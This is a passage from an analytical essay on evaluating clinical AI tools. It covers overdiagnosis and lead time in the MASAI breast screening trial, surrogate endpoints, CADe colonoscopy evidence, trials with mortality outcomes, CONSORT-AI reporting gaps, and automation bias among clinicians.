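### Found earlier or found needlessly

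Lead time is the time by which screening brings a diagnosis forward. Suppose a woman's tumour would cause a lump in 2030 and kill her in 2034. If a mammogram reveals it in 2027 but treatment makes no difference, she still dies in 2034. She lives seven years after her diagnosis instead of four, so survival figures improve even though she lives no longer. Researchers avoid this bias by counting deaths from the date of randomisation.

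Overdiagnosis is the detection of a real cancer that would never have harmed the patient, perhaps because it grew very slowly or she would have died of something else first. It differs from a false alarm, where further tests find no cancer. Doctors treat most of the cancers they find, so they rarely learn what an individual tumour would have done if left untreated. Researchers must therefore estimate overdiagnosis by comparing groups. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* gives a range of estimates for breast screening from about 10% to more than 50%. AuntMinnie's *Breast cancer overdiagnosis rates are low in mammography screening* covers a study that found little or no overdiagnosis. The study's researchers attribute the disagreement partly to differences in method, including whether to count in situ cancers and how to allow for lead time.

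In a randomised trial, lead time and overdiagnosis look the same at first, because both give the group with the more sensitive test more diagnosed cancers. The other group's total catches up if the extra cancers were found early, as its own tumours cause symptoms or appear at later screens, but not if the extra cancers were overdiagnosed.

### MASAI's 65 extra cancers

Radiologists in MASAI's AI group found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening than those in the double-reading group, but the AI group had only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Counting both kinds, 420 women in the AI group had a known cancer, against 355 in the double-reading group, a difference of 65, or about 1.2 per 1,000. Chance may account for some of this excess, since its rough 95% confidence interval runs from 10 to 120 women. The rest are cancers that AI helped to find early, or overdiagnosed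 ones.

Two years of follow-up cannot distinguish between these possibilities. If the radiologists missed a tumour in a woman in the comparison group, and it caused no symptoms before her next screen, it appears in neither count.

The trial measured a sensitivity of 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, but overdiagnosed cancers inflate these figures. If all 65 extra cancers found with AI were overdiagnosed, leaving them out would lower the sensitivity with AI to 273 of 355, or about 77%, and chance could easily explain the remaining gap of 3 percentage points. If all 65 were instead dangerous cancers found early, the comparison group presumably had about 65 similar cancers that nobody had yet found. Counting those as missed would lower that group's sensitivity to 262 of 420, or about 62%, and AI's advantage would be 18 percentage points.

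Hernström and colleagues examined the types of cancer found. About half of the additional in situ cancers were of the highest grade, which is likely to become invasive, and none were of the lowest. The researchers accept that the additional intermediate-grade cancers might add to overdiagnosis, though there were only nine. Radiologists also found 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, against 6 in the comparison group. But the largest increase among invasive cancers was in grade I, the least abnormal under the microscope (100 against 67).

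In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel suggests that the extra cancers reflect real benefit and not overdiagnosis, because most were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That conclusion is premature, because an overdiagnosed invasive cancer would probably also be small and confined to the breast.

Gommers and colleagues reported interval cancers, and adding these to the cancers found at screening is more informative. In the table, "aggressive" means any molecular subtype except luminal A, which has the best prognosis.

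| Type of cancer | AI group: screening + interval | Comparison group: screening + interval | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| In situ | 68 + 7 = 75 | 45 + 4 = 49 | 26 |
| Invasive, aggressive | 98 + 43 = 141 | 77 + 59 = 136 | 5 |
| Invasive, other | 172 + 32 = 204 | 140 + 30 = 170 | 34 |
| All | 338 + 82 = 420 | 262 + 93 = 355 | 65 |

The total number of aggressive cancers was nearly the same in both groups. Radiologists using AI found 21 more at screening, and 16 fewer were found afterwards, as we would expect if AI had led to earlier diagnosis. Nearly all of the excess is in the other two rows. Those cancers are the most likely to be overdiagnosed, but they also tend to grow slowly, so their lead times would be long too. The numbers are small enough that chance could have produced this pattern.

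Later screening rounds could help show whether the extra cancers were found early. If they were, the AI group should have fewer cancers at its next screens, provided that radiologists read both groups' mammograms in the same way.

### When a surrogate can stand in for deaths

Overdiagnosing small tumours cannot reduce the number of large ones, so the number of advanced cancers is a better guide than sensitivity to whether patients benefit. In MASAI, 82 women in the AI group had a tumour larger than 20 mm, found at screening or between screenings, compared with 96 in the other group. The ratio is 0.85, with a rough confidence interval from 0.63 to 1.14, so the difference is encouraging but could be due to chance.

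Fewer advanced cancers may not mean fewer deaths. In *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint*, Sasieni, Brentnall and Duffy (2026) explain that a surrogate must pass two tests. It must predict death in individual patients, which cancer stage does very well. The effect of screening on the surrogate must also predict the effect of screening on deaths, which is much harder to establish.

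Their model shows how a fall in advanced cancers can reduce deaths by a smaller proportion, or not at all. For breast cancer, they assume that 40% of patients with advanced cancer and 10% of those with early cancer die of it, figures that are higher than today's. Among 1,000 women with advanced cancer and 2,000 with early cancer, the expected number of deaths is then 400 + 200 = 600. If screening finds 150 of the advanced cancers while they are still early, and those women do as well as others with early cancer, there are 340 + 215 = 555 deaths. Advanced cancers have fallen by 15% and deaths by 7.5%. But if the 150 women's tumours are just as deadly when found early, 60 of them still die and the total remains 600, despite the same 15% fall in advanced cancers.

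Researchers often try to validate a surrogate by checking whether trials with larger effects on it also have larger effects on deaths. Sasieni and colleagues simulated such trials across several types of cancer. The average correlation was only 0.61 when all the benefit came from finding cancers at an earlier stage. It was still 0.41 when earlier detection saved nobody, because a trial that by chance has fewer advanced cancers also tends to have fewer deaths. The correlation is therefore a poor test of whether a surrogate can be trusted.

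They recommend checking the causal steps instead: whether patients with early cancer survive much longer than those with advanced cancer, whether most deaths come from cancers found at an advanced stage, and whether patients with positive screens get prompt and proper treatment. Their work compares screening with no screening, but the same questions apply when researchers compare two ways of reading a mammogram.

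A test might preferentially find cancers whose outlook doesn't depend on when they are treated. It is hard to predict which cancers a model will detect most readily when nobody can list the features it uses. MASAI's radiologists found fewer invasive lobular cancers with AI than without it (31 against 40), though that may be chance. Sasieni and colleagues suggest running a new test on patients at the time of diagnosis, then comparing survival, stage by stage, between those whose cancers the test detects and those whose cancers it misses. This check matters more for opaque models, and it would reveal the problem even if the model remained opaque.

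Interval cancers are a reasonable surrogate by these standards because they have a worse prognosis. But a tool that finds these cancers earlier helps patients only if it finds them early enough for treatment to work better.

### Simulating ten years after a colonoscopy

None of the 44 colonoscopy trials in the 2024 review measured how many people later developed bowel cancer or died of it. In *Benefits, burden, and harms of computer aided polyp detection with artificial intelligence*, Hassan, Repici and colleagues (2025) estimated these outcomes with a microsimulation, a computer model that simulates what happens to individual imaginary people over time, using probabilities from real studies.

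The researchers simulated four cohorts of 100,000 Europeans aged 60 to 69. Two had a colonoscopy as their first screening test, one with CADe and one without. The other two had a colonoscopy after a stool test, again with and without CADe. The table gives the results over ten years.

| Per 100,000 people | Without CADe | With CADe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopy as first test: bowel cancers | 824 | 713 | −111 |
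| Colonoscopy as first test: people needing surveillance | 26,453 | 32,819 | +6,366 |
| Colonoscopy after stool test: bowel cancers | 5,820 | 5,770 | −50 |
| Colonoscopy after stool test: people needing surveillance | 52,263 | 53,082 | +819 |

When colonoscopy was the first test, CADe led to about 57 more people being sent for surveillance (further colonoscopies after polyp removal) for each cancer it prevented. It also prevented about 20 deaths per 100,000 people. The model predicted no significant difference in complications such as bleeding. It is uncertain whether CADe reduces or increases cancers, since the interval for the first comparison runs from 430 fewer cancers to 210 more.

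The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE) sets out the model's main assumptions in its position statement, *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance*. Everyone in the model attends screening and surveillance, but in practice some people do not. More importantly, the model takes the link between adenoma detection and later cancer from an observational study, which found that patients of endoscopists who detect more adenomas are less likely to develop cancer. The model assumes that raising the detection rate with software brings a similar benefit.

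That assumption may be too generous. An endoscopist with a high detection rate may also clean the bowel more thoroughly, look behind more folds and remove polyps more completely, and the software does none of this. The entire predicted benefit is a fall in cancers diagnosed after the colonoscopy, from 34 to 23 per 10,000 people, or about a third. CADe seems unlikely to achieve that, because it mostly finds additional tiny adenomas and barely changes the number of advanced ones detected. Hassan and colleagues acknowledge that their results are sensitive to this assumption, and they rate all of them as low certainty. Because the simulation assumes that the adenoma detection rate is a good surrogate, it can't provide evidence that it is one.

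A trial could provide that evidence, but it would have to be very large. By a standard calculation, researchers would need to follow about 37,000 people in each group for ten years to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 34 to 23 cancers per 10,000. That is about twice as many people as took part in all 44 trials. Detecting the predicted fall in deaths, from 15 to 13 per 10,000, would take more than half a million people in each group.

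### Three panels and three answers

Three expert panels considered much the same evidence and reached different conclusions. The panel convened by the medical journal *The BMJ* suggested against routine use of CADe (Foroutan, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025, *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy*). It judged that any benefit was small and very uncertain, while many patients would face more frequent colonoscopies. The recommendation was weak, meaning that the panel expected informed patients to make different choices, and it accepted that some might choose CADe where it was available.

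The ESGE panel used the BMJ panel's evidence and also made a weak recommendation, voting 13 to 6 in favour of CADe for screening and surveillance. Only members without financial interests in CADe products could vote. The majority gave more weight to the chance of avoiding cancer, and the minority to the burden of surveillance and overdiagnosis. Polyps can be overdiagnosed, as cancers can, because many small adenomas would never become dangerous.

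The American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation for or against using computer-aided detection (CADe) software in colonoscopy. It accepted that the software helps doctors find polyps but was not convinced that it prevents cancer. It wants future research to focus on outcomes such as cancers diagnosed after a colonoscopy, and to reconsider how often patients need surveillance when CADe finds more polyps.

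The disagreement is mostly about values. The BMJ panel thought most well-informed patients would decline CADe, while the ESGE panel thought most would want it. According to the ESGE statement, the BMJ panel had found no relevant studies of patients' preferences about CADe, so both panels were inferring what patients would say. Researchers could find out by telling people the predicted benefits and burdens and asking them to choose, which would cost far less than another trial.

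The BMJ panel, the ESGE panel and the AGA's summary do not include the networks' opacity among their reasons. Even with a complete list of the features a CADe product uses, a panel would not know how many of the extra adenomas would have become cancers.

### Trials that counted deaths

Lin, Liu and colleagues' *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports a randomised trial whose primary endpoint was a reduction in deaths. The cardiologist Eric Topol introduced the trial in *When medical AI is lifesaving* (2024), where he wrote that none of the 88 randomised trials of medical AI he had just reviewed had that primary endpoint.

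The trial included 15,965 patients and 39 doctors in Taiwan. A neural network read each patient's electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and estimated the risk of death. In the intervention group, doctors received the AI report and a warning if the estimated risk was higher than that of 95% of a reference population. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the intervention group had died, compared with 4.3% in the control group, or about one fewer death for every 140 patients. The hazard ratio, which compares death rates over time, was 0.83, with a confidence interval from 0.70 to 0.99.

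The reduction in deaths was mainly among patients with high-risk ECGs (hazard ratio 0.69), as expected if the warnings caused it. These patients also received more intensive care than similar patients in the control group. But the researchers say they do not yet fully know how the warnings reduced deaths.

This is close to the kind of evidence London asks for. The outcome matters to every patient, and lead time and overdiagnosis cannot distort it. Among the measures Lin and colleagues checked, the score correlated most with age, heart rate and a standard measure of how ill a patient is. In the control group, high scores also predicted deaths from cancer and sepsis, so the network was not simply detecting heart disease.

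The result still needs repeating. The upper end of the confidence interval is barely below 1. Among high-risk patients, 0.2% died of heart problems with the warnings and 2.4% without them, a reduction of more than 90%. If about a tenth of patients had high-risk ECGs, that is roughly 2 deaths with the warnings and 19 without. Such a large effect based on so few deaths is probably an overestimate. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* notes that the researchers randomised individual patients, so the same doctors may have treated both groups. If intensive care beds were scarce, a warning about one patient could have made it harder for a control patient to get a bed. Part of the difference would then come from moving care between patients, and would disappear if every patient's doctor received warnings.

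Another Taiwanese trial used AI to find patients whose hearts were pumping weakly. Doctors with the AI results made new diagnoses at about one and a half times the rate of those without them. But *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* reports almost the same death rate in both groups (4.3% with AI and 4.5% without it). The large increase in diagnoses therefore doesn't show that AI reduced deaths, though the trial could easily have missed a benefit because deaths were a secondary endpoint and the new diagnoses affected only a small share of patients.

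### Strokes, heart attacks and failed treatment

Ong, Ang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care*, reviewed 31 randomised trials. Twenty-two reported a significant benefit on their primary endpoint, but most of those measured outcomes such as the time to complete a scan or the number of new diagnoses. Only three trials had what the reviewers call a hard clinical endpoint, and all three favoured AI. One was the ECG trial. In another, doctors used AI to choose where to destroy small areas of heart tissue in patients with persistent atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and the condition returned much less often within a year (hazard ratio 0.30).

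The third was a Chinese trial of software that helps doctors treat strokes. The researchers randomised whole hospitals or similar groups, covering 21,603 patients, and counted new strokes, heart attacks and deaths from vascular disease over three months. The rate of these events was about a quarter lower with the software (hazard ratio 0.74, interval 0.58 to 0.93).

Ong and colleagues combined this trial with two others that used AI to interpret heart scans. Major cardiovascular events occurred in 3.2% of patients with AI and 4.3% without it. But more than 90% of the patients came from the stroke trial, and removing any one of the three trials made the result non-significant. The reviewers rated the evidence as low certainty. They also noted that none of the 31 trials included a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a particular step, such as an earlier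 change of treatment. Such an analysis could show how AI helped patients without explaining the model's computations.

There is less evidence of this kind for large language models, which generate text. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a 2025 trial at 16 clinics in Kenya. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide much of the care there, to use electronic records with or without a language model. The model read their notes during the visit and flagged possible problems. The primary endpoint was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

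Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the model and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After statistical adjustment, the odds ratio was 0.77 (interval 0.55 to 1.08). Failure was slightly more common with the model in the raw figures but less common after adjustment, so the estimate depends heavily on the adjustment. Neither result establishes a difference. Hospital admissions and deaths were also similar, according to epocrates.

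Yet the clinicians' decisions did improve, as the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports. An earlier study of the tool, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), covered 39,849 visits and found that clinicians who had the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

Some of the tool's advice was harmful, which may have offset part of the benefit. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* evaluated 1,469 records from 2024. Reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 visits, and 67 of these recommendations ended up in the final notes. In 118 visits, the tool's advice fully removed a risk in the clinician's original notes.

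The trial may also have been too small to show a benefit. Even if clinical errors caused every treatment failure and the tool prevented 13% of them, the 94 failures in the comparison group would correspond to about 82 in the AI group, and a difference of that size often arises by chance. But some treatments fail without anyone making a mistake, and many patients recover despite one. Two weeks is also too short to learn whether a better decision about high blood pressure or diabetes prevented a stroke years later.

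## Reporting standards and surveys of published trials

Most people who rely on a trial never see its data and have to judge it from the published report. If the authors leave out which version of the software they used, or what happened when it failed, readers can't tell what the result applies to. Medical journals try to prevent such omissions with checklists. CONSORT lists what authors should include in the report of a randomised trial. SPIRIT covers protocols, the plans researchers write before a trial starts. In 2020 an international group published additions to both for trials of AI.

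### What the AI checklists cover

Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020) describe how they chose the items in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*. In May 2019 they searched the US trial registry and found 316 AI trials, of which 62 were complete and only seven had published results. From these trials, earlier research and expert advice, they drew up 29 candidate items. In an online survey, 103 people, including doctors, statisticians, computer scientists, regulators and patients, scored each item for importance, and 91 responded to a second round. In January 2020, 31 of the participants met in Birmingham for two days to vote. An item needed 80% of the votes to pass, and one about poor-quality input data got 77%, then 97% after the group reworded it.

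The checklist for trial reports, CONSORT-AI, has 14 items. Among other things, authors should state:

- the intended use of the AI "in the context of the clinical pathway", and its intended users
- "which version of the AI algorithm was used"
- how they acquired and selected the input data, and how they handled data that were poor or unavailable
- any "human–AI interaction" in preparing the inputs, and the expertise that users needed
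- what the output was, and how it "contributed to decision-making or other elements of clinical practice"
- the "results of any analysis of performance errors", or why nobody did one
- whether and how others can get access to the AI or its code

For MASAI, this would include naming the software as Transpara 1.7.0, saying that the 342 women for whom it failed had standard reading instead, and explaining that a second radiologist read examinations that scored 10.

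SPIRIT-AI has 15 items, most of them the same as those in CONSORT-AI but worded as plans. *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence* adds that authors should describe any existing evidence for the AI and consider whether it comes from a use, setting and population similar to the trial's. Researchers should also say in advance whether they will analyse errors, which makes it harder to drop the analysis unnoticed if the errors reflect badly on the AI.

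### Nothing about features

Under CONSORT-AI, authors should name the type of model, such as a convolutional neural network, but no item requires them to say which features it relies on. The glossary has an entry for heat maps, but no item requires authors to provide them. Authors can satisfy the item on code by stating that the company shares nothing, and even a published network would need interpreting to show which features it relies on.

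So a trial report can meet every item even if the model is completely opaque. There is some circumstantial evidence that the group favoured the Validation View, on which validation is enough without an explanation. Liu and colleagues worried that AI systems can make errors that people cannot easily detect or explain, and they responded with the item on error analysis, which helps readers learn where a model fails but not necessarily why. The contributors also included Andrew Beam, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Melissa McCradden, who have all argued for validation over explanation.

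A better explanation for why CONSORT-AI doesn't require authors to explain how a model works is that reporting guidelines are meant to help authors describe what they did and found. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 statement*, point out that CONSORT contains no recommendations for designing trials and is not a tool for assessing their quality. It also doesn't require authors to explain how a drug works, and nobody takes this to mean that drug mechanisms are unimportant. Authors also can't report how a model works if nobody knows. A supporter of the Explanation View could accept all 14 CONSORT-AI items and still say that a clinician needs more than a well-reported trial before she acts on an output.

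Still, the group could have asked authors to state what anyone knows about the features, even if that is nothing, just as it asked them to state whether the code is available. Authors would have had to add one sentence, and readers would have learned whether anyone had looked for shortcuts.

### The 2025 revisions

CONSORT-AI supplements the 2010 version of CONSORT, which Hopewell and colleagues replaced in April 2025 with a 30-item checklist. They say that authors should no longer use the old version. Several of the new items are useful for AI trials. Authors should now report who was eligible to deliver the intervention, how they actually delivered it, and any financial conflicts of interest. The *SPIRIT 2025 Statement* has 34 items and replaces the 2013 version.

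The numbering of the AI items no longer matches the main checklist. For example, error analysis is listed under item 19, on harms, but harms is now item 27. Hopewell and colleagues advise authors to keep using the existing extensions until their developers have aligned them with the new version. Moher, Boutron and colleagues write in *Improving the completeness and transparency of protocols and reports of randomized trials* that the executive group behind both checklists plans to contact those developers and wants fewer extensions, because too many confuse authors.

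No update to CONSORT-AI or SPIRIT-AI seems to have appeared. In August 2026, EQUATOR Network's *Reporting guidelines under development for clinical trials* listed 32 projects, none of them a revision of either guideline. *Reporting of dog-assisted intervention trials* describes an extension whose developers have already checked it against the 2025 checklists and found that they didn't need to change its wording. Renumbering the AI items might be just as easy, but they were written before large language models came into medical use, and some of them fit chatbots badly.

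### What authors leave out

*Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) checked 74 reports against CONSORT-AI. All but one were about large language models. The table gives the share of applicable reports that covered each item fully.

| What authors should report | Fully reported |
|---|---|
| Intended use, in the title or abstract | 98.6% |
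| Output of the AI | 94.6% |
| How outputs contributed to decisions | 51.5% |
| Access to the AI or its code | 41.9% |
| Error analysis, or why there was none | 36.5% |
| Human–AI interaction in handling inputs | 33.8% |
| Version of the algorithm | 23.0% |
| How inputs were acquired and selected | 12.2% |
| How poor or unavailable inputs were handled | 0% |

Ko and colleagues used a strict scoring rule. They divided the items into questions and counted an item as fully reported only if a trial report covered every applicable question. On human–AI interaction, the average report covered 69% of the questions, so the 33.8% figure makes reporting look worse than it was. But on poor or unavailable inputs, the average was only 5%, and a more lenient rule would hardly have improved the result.

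The item on human–AI interaction is also narrower than its name suggests, covering only what people do with the data before the AI processes them. A separate item covers how the AI's outputs contribute to decisions. All 23 reports on tools for clinicians fully explained this, but only 6 of 38 reports on tools for patients and the public did.

Only nine of the 74 reports cited CONSORT-AI. Those nine covered 64% of the applicable items, compared with 47% for the rest. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference was significant only for human–AI interaction and access to the code. Authors who cite a checklist may be more careful in general, so the checklist may not account for the whole difference.

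Surveys of AI trials in general have found better reporting. Ko and colleagues report that Martindale and colleagues (2024) reviewed 65 trials and found that the median trial met 90% of the checklist, while Zhong and colleagues (2025) found that trials in primary care adequately reported 65% of the applicable items. Reporting was weak in similar areas, namely software versions, poor-quality inputs, errors and access. A survey of trials in ophthalmology found none that reported performance errors.

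Small differences between surveys mean little, because raters disagree. Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials*, rated 41 AI trials that another team had already rated on the same items. Agreement between the two teams was 0.65, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The study mainly tested language models as raters, and the best model matched the other team's ratings for 86.5% of items.

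### Three successes in every four trials

Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, reviewed 54 randomised trials and classed 40 as positive, nine as neutral, four as mixed and one as negative. They relied mainly on each trial's primary endpoint, but also considered the size of the effect and how the trial's authors interpreted it. The figures are approximate, because the counts for different kinds of AI don't quite add up to the totals, and the reviewers classed a diabetes prevention trial as neutral although it met its aim of showing that an AI programme was not inferior to human coaches. But the share of successes is close to the 22 of 31 in Ong and colleagues' review of heart and stroke trials.

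Many of these successes were improvements in care processes, not in health. In one trial, software prompted doctors to talk to patients about serious illness, and the share of patients with a documented conversation rose from 3.4% to 13.5%. In another, patients wore their breathing masks for about an hour longer each day. Ceccarelli and colleagues report that 34 of the 54 trials had only clinical outcomes, but they count diagnostic accuracy and adherence to treatment as clinical. In a trial that measured both process and health, an AI tool cut the time doctors needed to review an asthma patient's records from 11.3 minutes to 3.5, but asthma attacks did not change significantly.

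In a trial with 6,848 pneumonia patients, the odds of dying within 30 days were 38% lower with AI decision support. But the reviewers judged this trial and 11 others to be at high risk of bias. Of those 12 trials, 11 reported a benefit, compared with about 11 of the 16 at low risk of bias. The difference could be due to chance, but it is a reason to treat the overall success rate with caution.

Another reason is publication bias, which arises when researchers or journals are less likely to publish disappointing results. Researchers often choose a sample size that gives them an 80% chance of detecting the effect they hope for. If all 54 tools had worked as hoped, about 43 such trials would have succeeded, compared with about 29 if only two thirds had worked and the rest had made no difference. The 40 successes therefore suggest either that nearly every tool worked or that some failures are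 missing from the literature.

The choice of endpoints may account for part of the excess. A trial of software that summarises records is very likely to show that doctors spend less time reading them, so the trial's chance of success may be well above 80%. But some results also appear to be missing. In the 2019 registry search, 55 of the 62 completed trials had published no results, though some had probably finished only recently.

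Even without publication bias, the number of successful trials would be a poor guide for a hospital. Counting gives a trial with 20 participants the same weight as one with 288,832 clinical interactions. Nearly every trial also tested a different system, so 40 successes are mostly single results for different systems. A hospital considering a particular tool would do better to search the registries for every trial of that tool and ask what happened to the ones without results.

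### The omissions that matter most

Someone who can't explain a model but trusts it because of a trial needs to know exactly what the trial tested, so a missing version number is a serious omission. If the model is readable, a hospital could check whether its own version relies on the same features as the one described in the trial, but it can identify an opaque model only by its name and version number.

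Reports on language models need to give more than a version number. Ko and colleagues point out that "GPT-4" has referred to several models with different performance. A model's answers also depend on the system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before the user types anything, and only 27% of the reports included it. The answers depend on the temperature too, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of words. In a simulation that Ko and colleagues cite, GPT-4o's leading diagnosis for four emergency cases was always right at the lowest temperature but only 89.4% of the time at a higher one.

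Missing information about inputs can be worse, because it can hide a bias in the result. Suppose a trial assigns 1,000 patients to an AI that reads heart recordings and 1,000 to ordinary care, and the AI makes no difference. In each group, 50 patients die. The software cannot read the recordings of 100 patients in the AI group, many of them too ill to lie still, and 14 of these patients die. If the researchers drop all 100 from the analysis, the death rate in the AI group is 36 of 900, or 4%, compared with 5% in the other group, so the AI appears to have prevented a fifth of deaths. Readers can detect this bias only if the researchers report how many recordings were unusable and how they handled them.

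Even when a trial's analysis is sound, a hospital needs to know which inputs the researchers accepted. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trials of artificial intelligence interventions* gives the example of an AI that diagnoses arthritis from knee X-rays. If the researchers state the image quality they required, readers can tell whether the tool works only in ideal conditions. Otherwise, a clinic with older equipment might adopt a tool that can't read many of its images.

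It is less clear what a poor-quality input is for a chatbot. Ko and colleagues think the items on inputs assume data such as scans, which researchers can check before the AI processes them, whereas patients make up their questions as they go. This may be why no report fully covered the item on poor-quality inputs. But input quality still matters for chatbots, since Ko and colleagues cite evidence that the way users phrase a question can change a language model's accuracy by 8% to 50%. Authors could at least say whether users had templates or instructions, and what happened when someone left out an important symptom.

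For this argument, access to a working copy of a program matters more than access to its code. A trial can show that patients benefited from a program whose code is secret, but a working copy would let other researchers test the program on their own patients' data.

Error analysis matters more for opaque models than for readable ones, because there may be no other way to learn where they fail. Suppose two AI tools for breast screening each miss 20 cancers in trials of the same size. One tool's misses have nothing obvious in common, while 15 of the other's are in women with breast implants. A hospital using the second tool could have two radiologists read those women's mammograms and probably find some of the cancers the tool would have missed. The hospital can do this only if the researchers recorded which women had implants, sorted the errors and published what they found.

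## Whether trials test the algorithm or the people using it

When researchers randomise women to AI-supported screening, they assign them to a way of working that includes a version of the software, a threshold, a display, rules about who reads what, and staff with a certain amount of training. The results depend on all of these. For example, if a hospital's software tends to miss cancers in women with breast implants, giving those women a second reader will reduce the number of missed cancers without improving the software.

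### Taking the package apart

MASAI compared ordinary double reading with a package that combined triage (a second reader only for a score of 10) with visible scores and marks. It did not test the two parts of the package separately, so it fills only two cells of the table.

| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | Radiologists see no scores or marks | Radiologists see scores and marks |
|---|---|---|
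| Two readers for every examination | 5.0 | ? |
| Second reader only for a score of 10 | ? | 6.4 |

Two more groups would separate the effects of triage and marks. In the first, marks without triage, two radiologists would read every examination with the software's help. In the second, triage without marks, the software would decide how many radiologists read an examination, but they would not see its output. If marks without triage also found 6.4 cancers per 1,000, dropping most of the second readers did not reduce detection. If it found 6.8, triage lowered detection by 0.4 per 1,000, and a health service with enough radiologists would do better to keep both readers and add the marks. MASAI's result fits either possibility. If the effects of triage and marks simply add up, a trial with all four groups could estimate both without enrolling more women, because every woman would count towards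 both comparisons.

None of these groups would show how accurate the software is on its own. Researchers could measure that by running the software on the double-reading group's stored images and checking which of those women turned out to have cancer. The AI group's images would be a worse test, because the radiologists had seen the software's scores.

### Clinicians who know that AI is on trial

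In *Randomized Controlled Trials in Medical AI*, Genin and Grote (2021) accept that randomisation makes the patient groups comparable, but point out that clinicians can still bias the result.

A patient may do better simply because her doctor is better. This is a serious problem in trials with few clinicians, and most of the seven trials that Genin and Grote reviewed had between four and eight clinicians. If three of six clinicians are senior and researchers randomly choose three of the six to work with AI, there is a one in ten chance that all the senior clinicians end up in the same group. Genin and Grote recommend assigning patients to clinicians first and then randomising each patient to care with or without AI, so that each clinician's results with AI can be compared with her own results without it.

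Clinicians may also compete with the machine. This is known as the John Henry effect, after the railway worker of American folklore who died trying to outwork a steam drill. An endoscopist without CADe might search harder than usual to prove she doesn't need it, which would make the software look less useful than it is.

Pu Wang and colleagues tried to prevent such effects in their double-blind CADe trial. A senior endoscopist watched the software's output on a separate monitor and pointed out each alert to the operating endoscopist with a laser. In the comparison group, a sham system flagged things like bubbles and faeces. Genin and Grote object that these misleading alerts may have made the comparison group's care worse than ordinary colonoscopy. If they are right, the trial is much weaker evidence that CADe helps even when endoscopists don't know it is on.

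One alternative they suggest is to have a person in another room produce the alerts for some patients, so that the endoscopist wouldn't know whether a human or a machine was helping, while a further group had no alerts. Another is to run the software for everyone but show far fewer alerts for some patients, chosen at random. That would equalise expectations, but an endoscopist who relies on alerts may search less carefully, so patients with few alerts could be worse off than with no software.

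Genin and Grote also want trials to last longer than a few weeks, because clinicians' first reactions to a new tool may wear off. They want researchers to find out how AI changed clinicians' decisions, which they describe as looking for "an institutional and procedural pathway" rather than a biological one. That may require watching people at work as well as analysing outcomes.

### Why a better algorithm may not help its users

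Experiments with stored images can isolate how clinicians use an AI's output. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. They randomly and separately varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's estimate of the probability of disease and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, judged by agreement with a panel of five experts. Seeing the AI's estimates did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, but seeing the clinical history did.

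The AI did influence the radiologists, since the average gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%. But they gave it too little weight, and they treated its estimate as independent of their own although both came partly from the same X-ray. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, so the odds are 1 to 9, and a shadow on the X-ray multiplies the odds by four. The odds are then 4 to 9, a probability of 31%. If the AI responded to the same shadow and the radiologist treats its estimate as new evidence, she may multiply by four again and get 16 to 9, or 64%. Opacity makes this mistake hard to avoid, because she can't tell whether the AI responded to the shadow or to something she had missed.

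Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases are best read by either the radiologist or the AI alone. A trial of radiologists using this software might well have found no benefit, even though the algorithm outperformed most of them.

The choice of threshold can also make a result worse. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared AI with a human as the first of two readers. Final decisions were less accurate when AI read first (80.8% against 85.0%), because it raised more false alarms at the chosen threshold. But second readers were better at correcting AI, and the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when a wrong first opinion came from AI rather than a human. A different threshold might therefore improve the result with the same network and the same radiologists.

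### Following wrong outputs

Readers sometimes follow the software's mistakes, which is called automation bias. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on 20 brain scans. On scans where the software had marked something harmless, inexperienced readers saw nothing suspicious in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers saw nothing suspicious in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

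An AI's mistakes can also affect treatment without affecting the diagnosis. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which trainee radiologists saw wrong estimates of breast cancer risk. When they put a case in the right diagnostic category, they still changed their recommendation to follow the wrong estimate 19.4% of the time. A trial that measured only diagnostic accuracy would not detect these changes.

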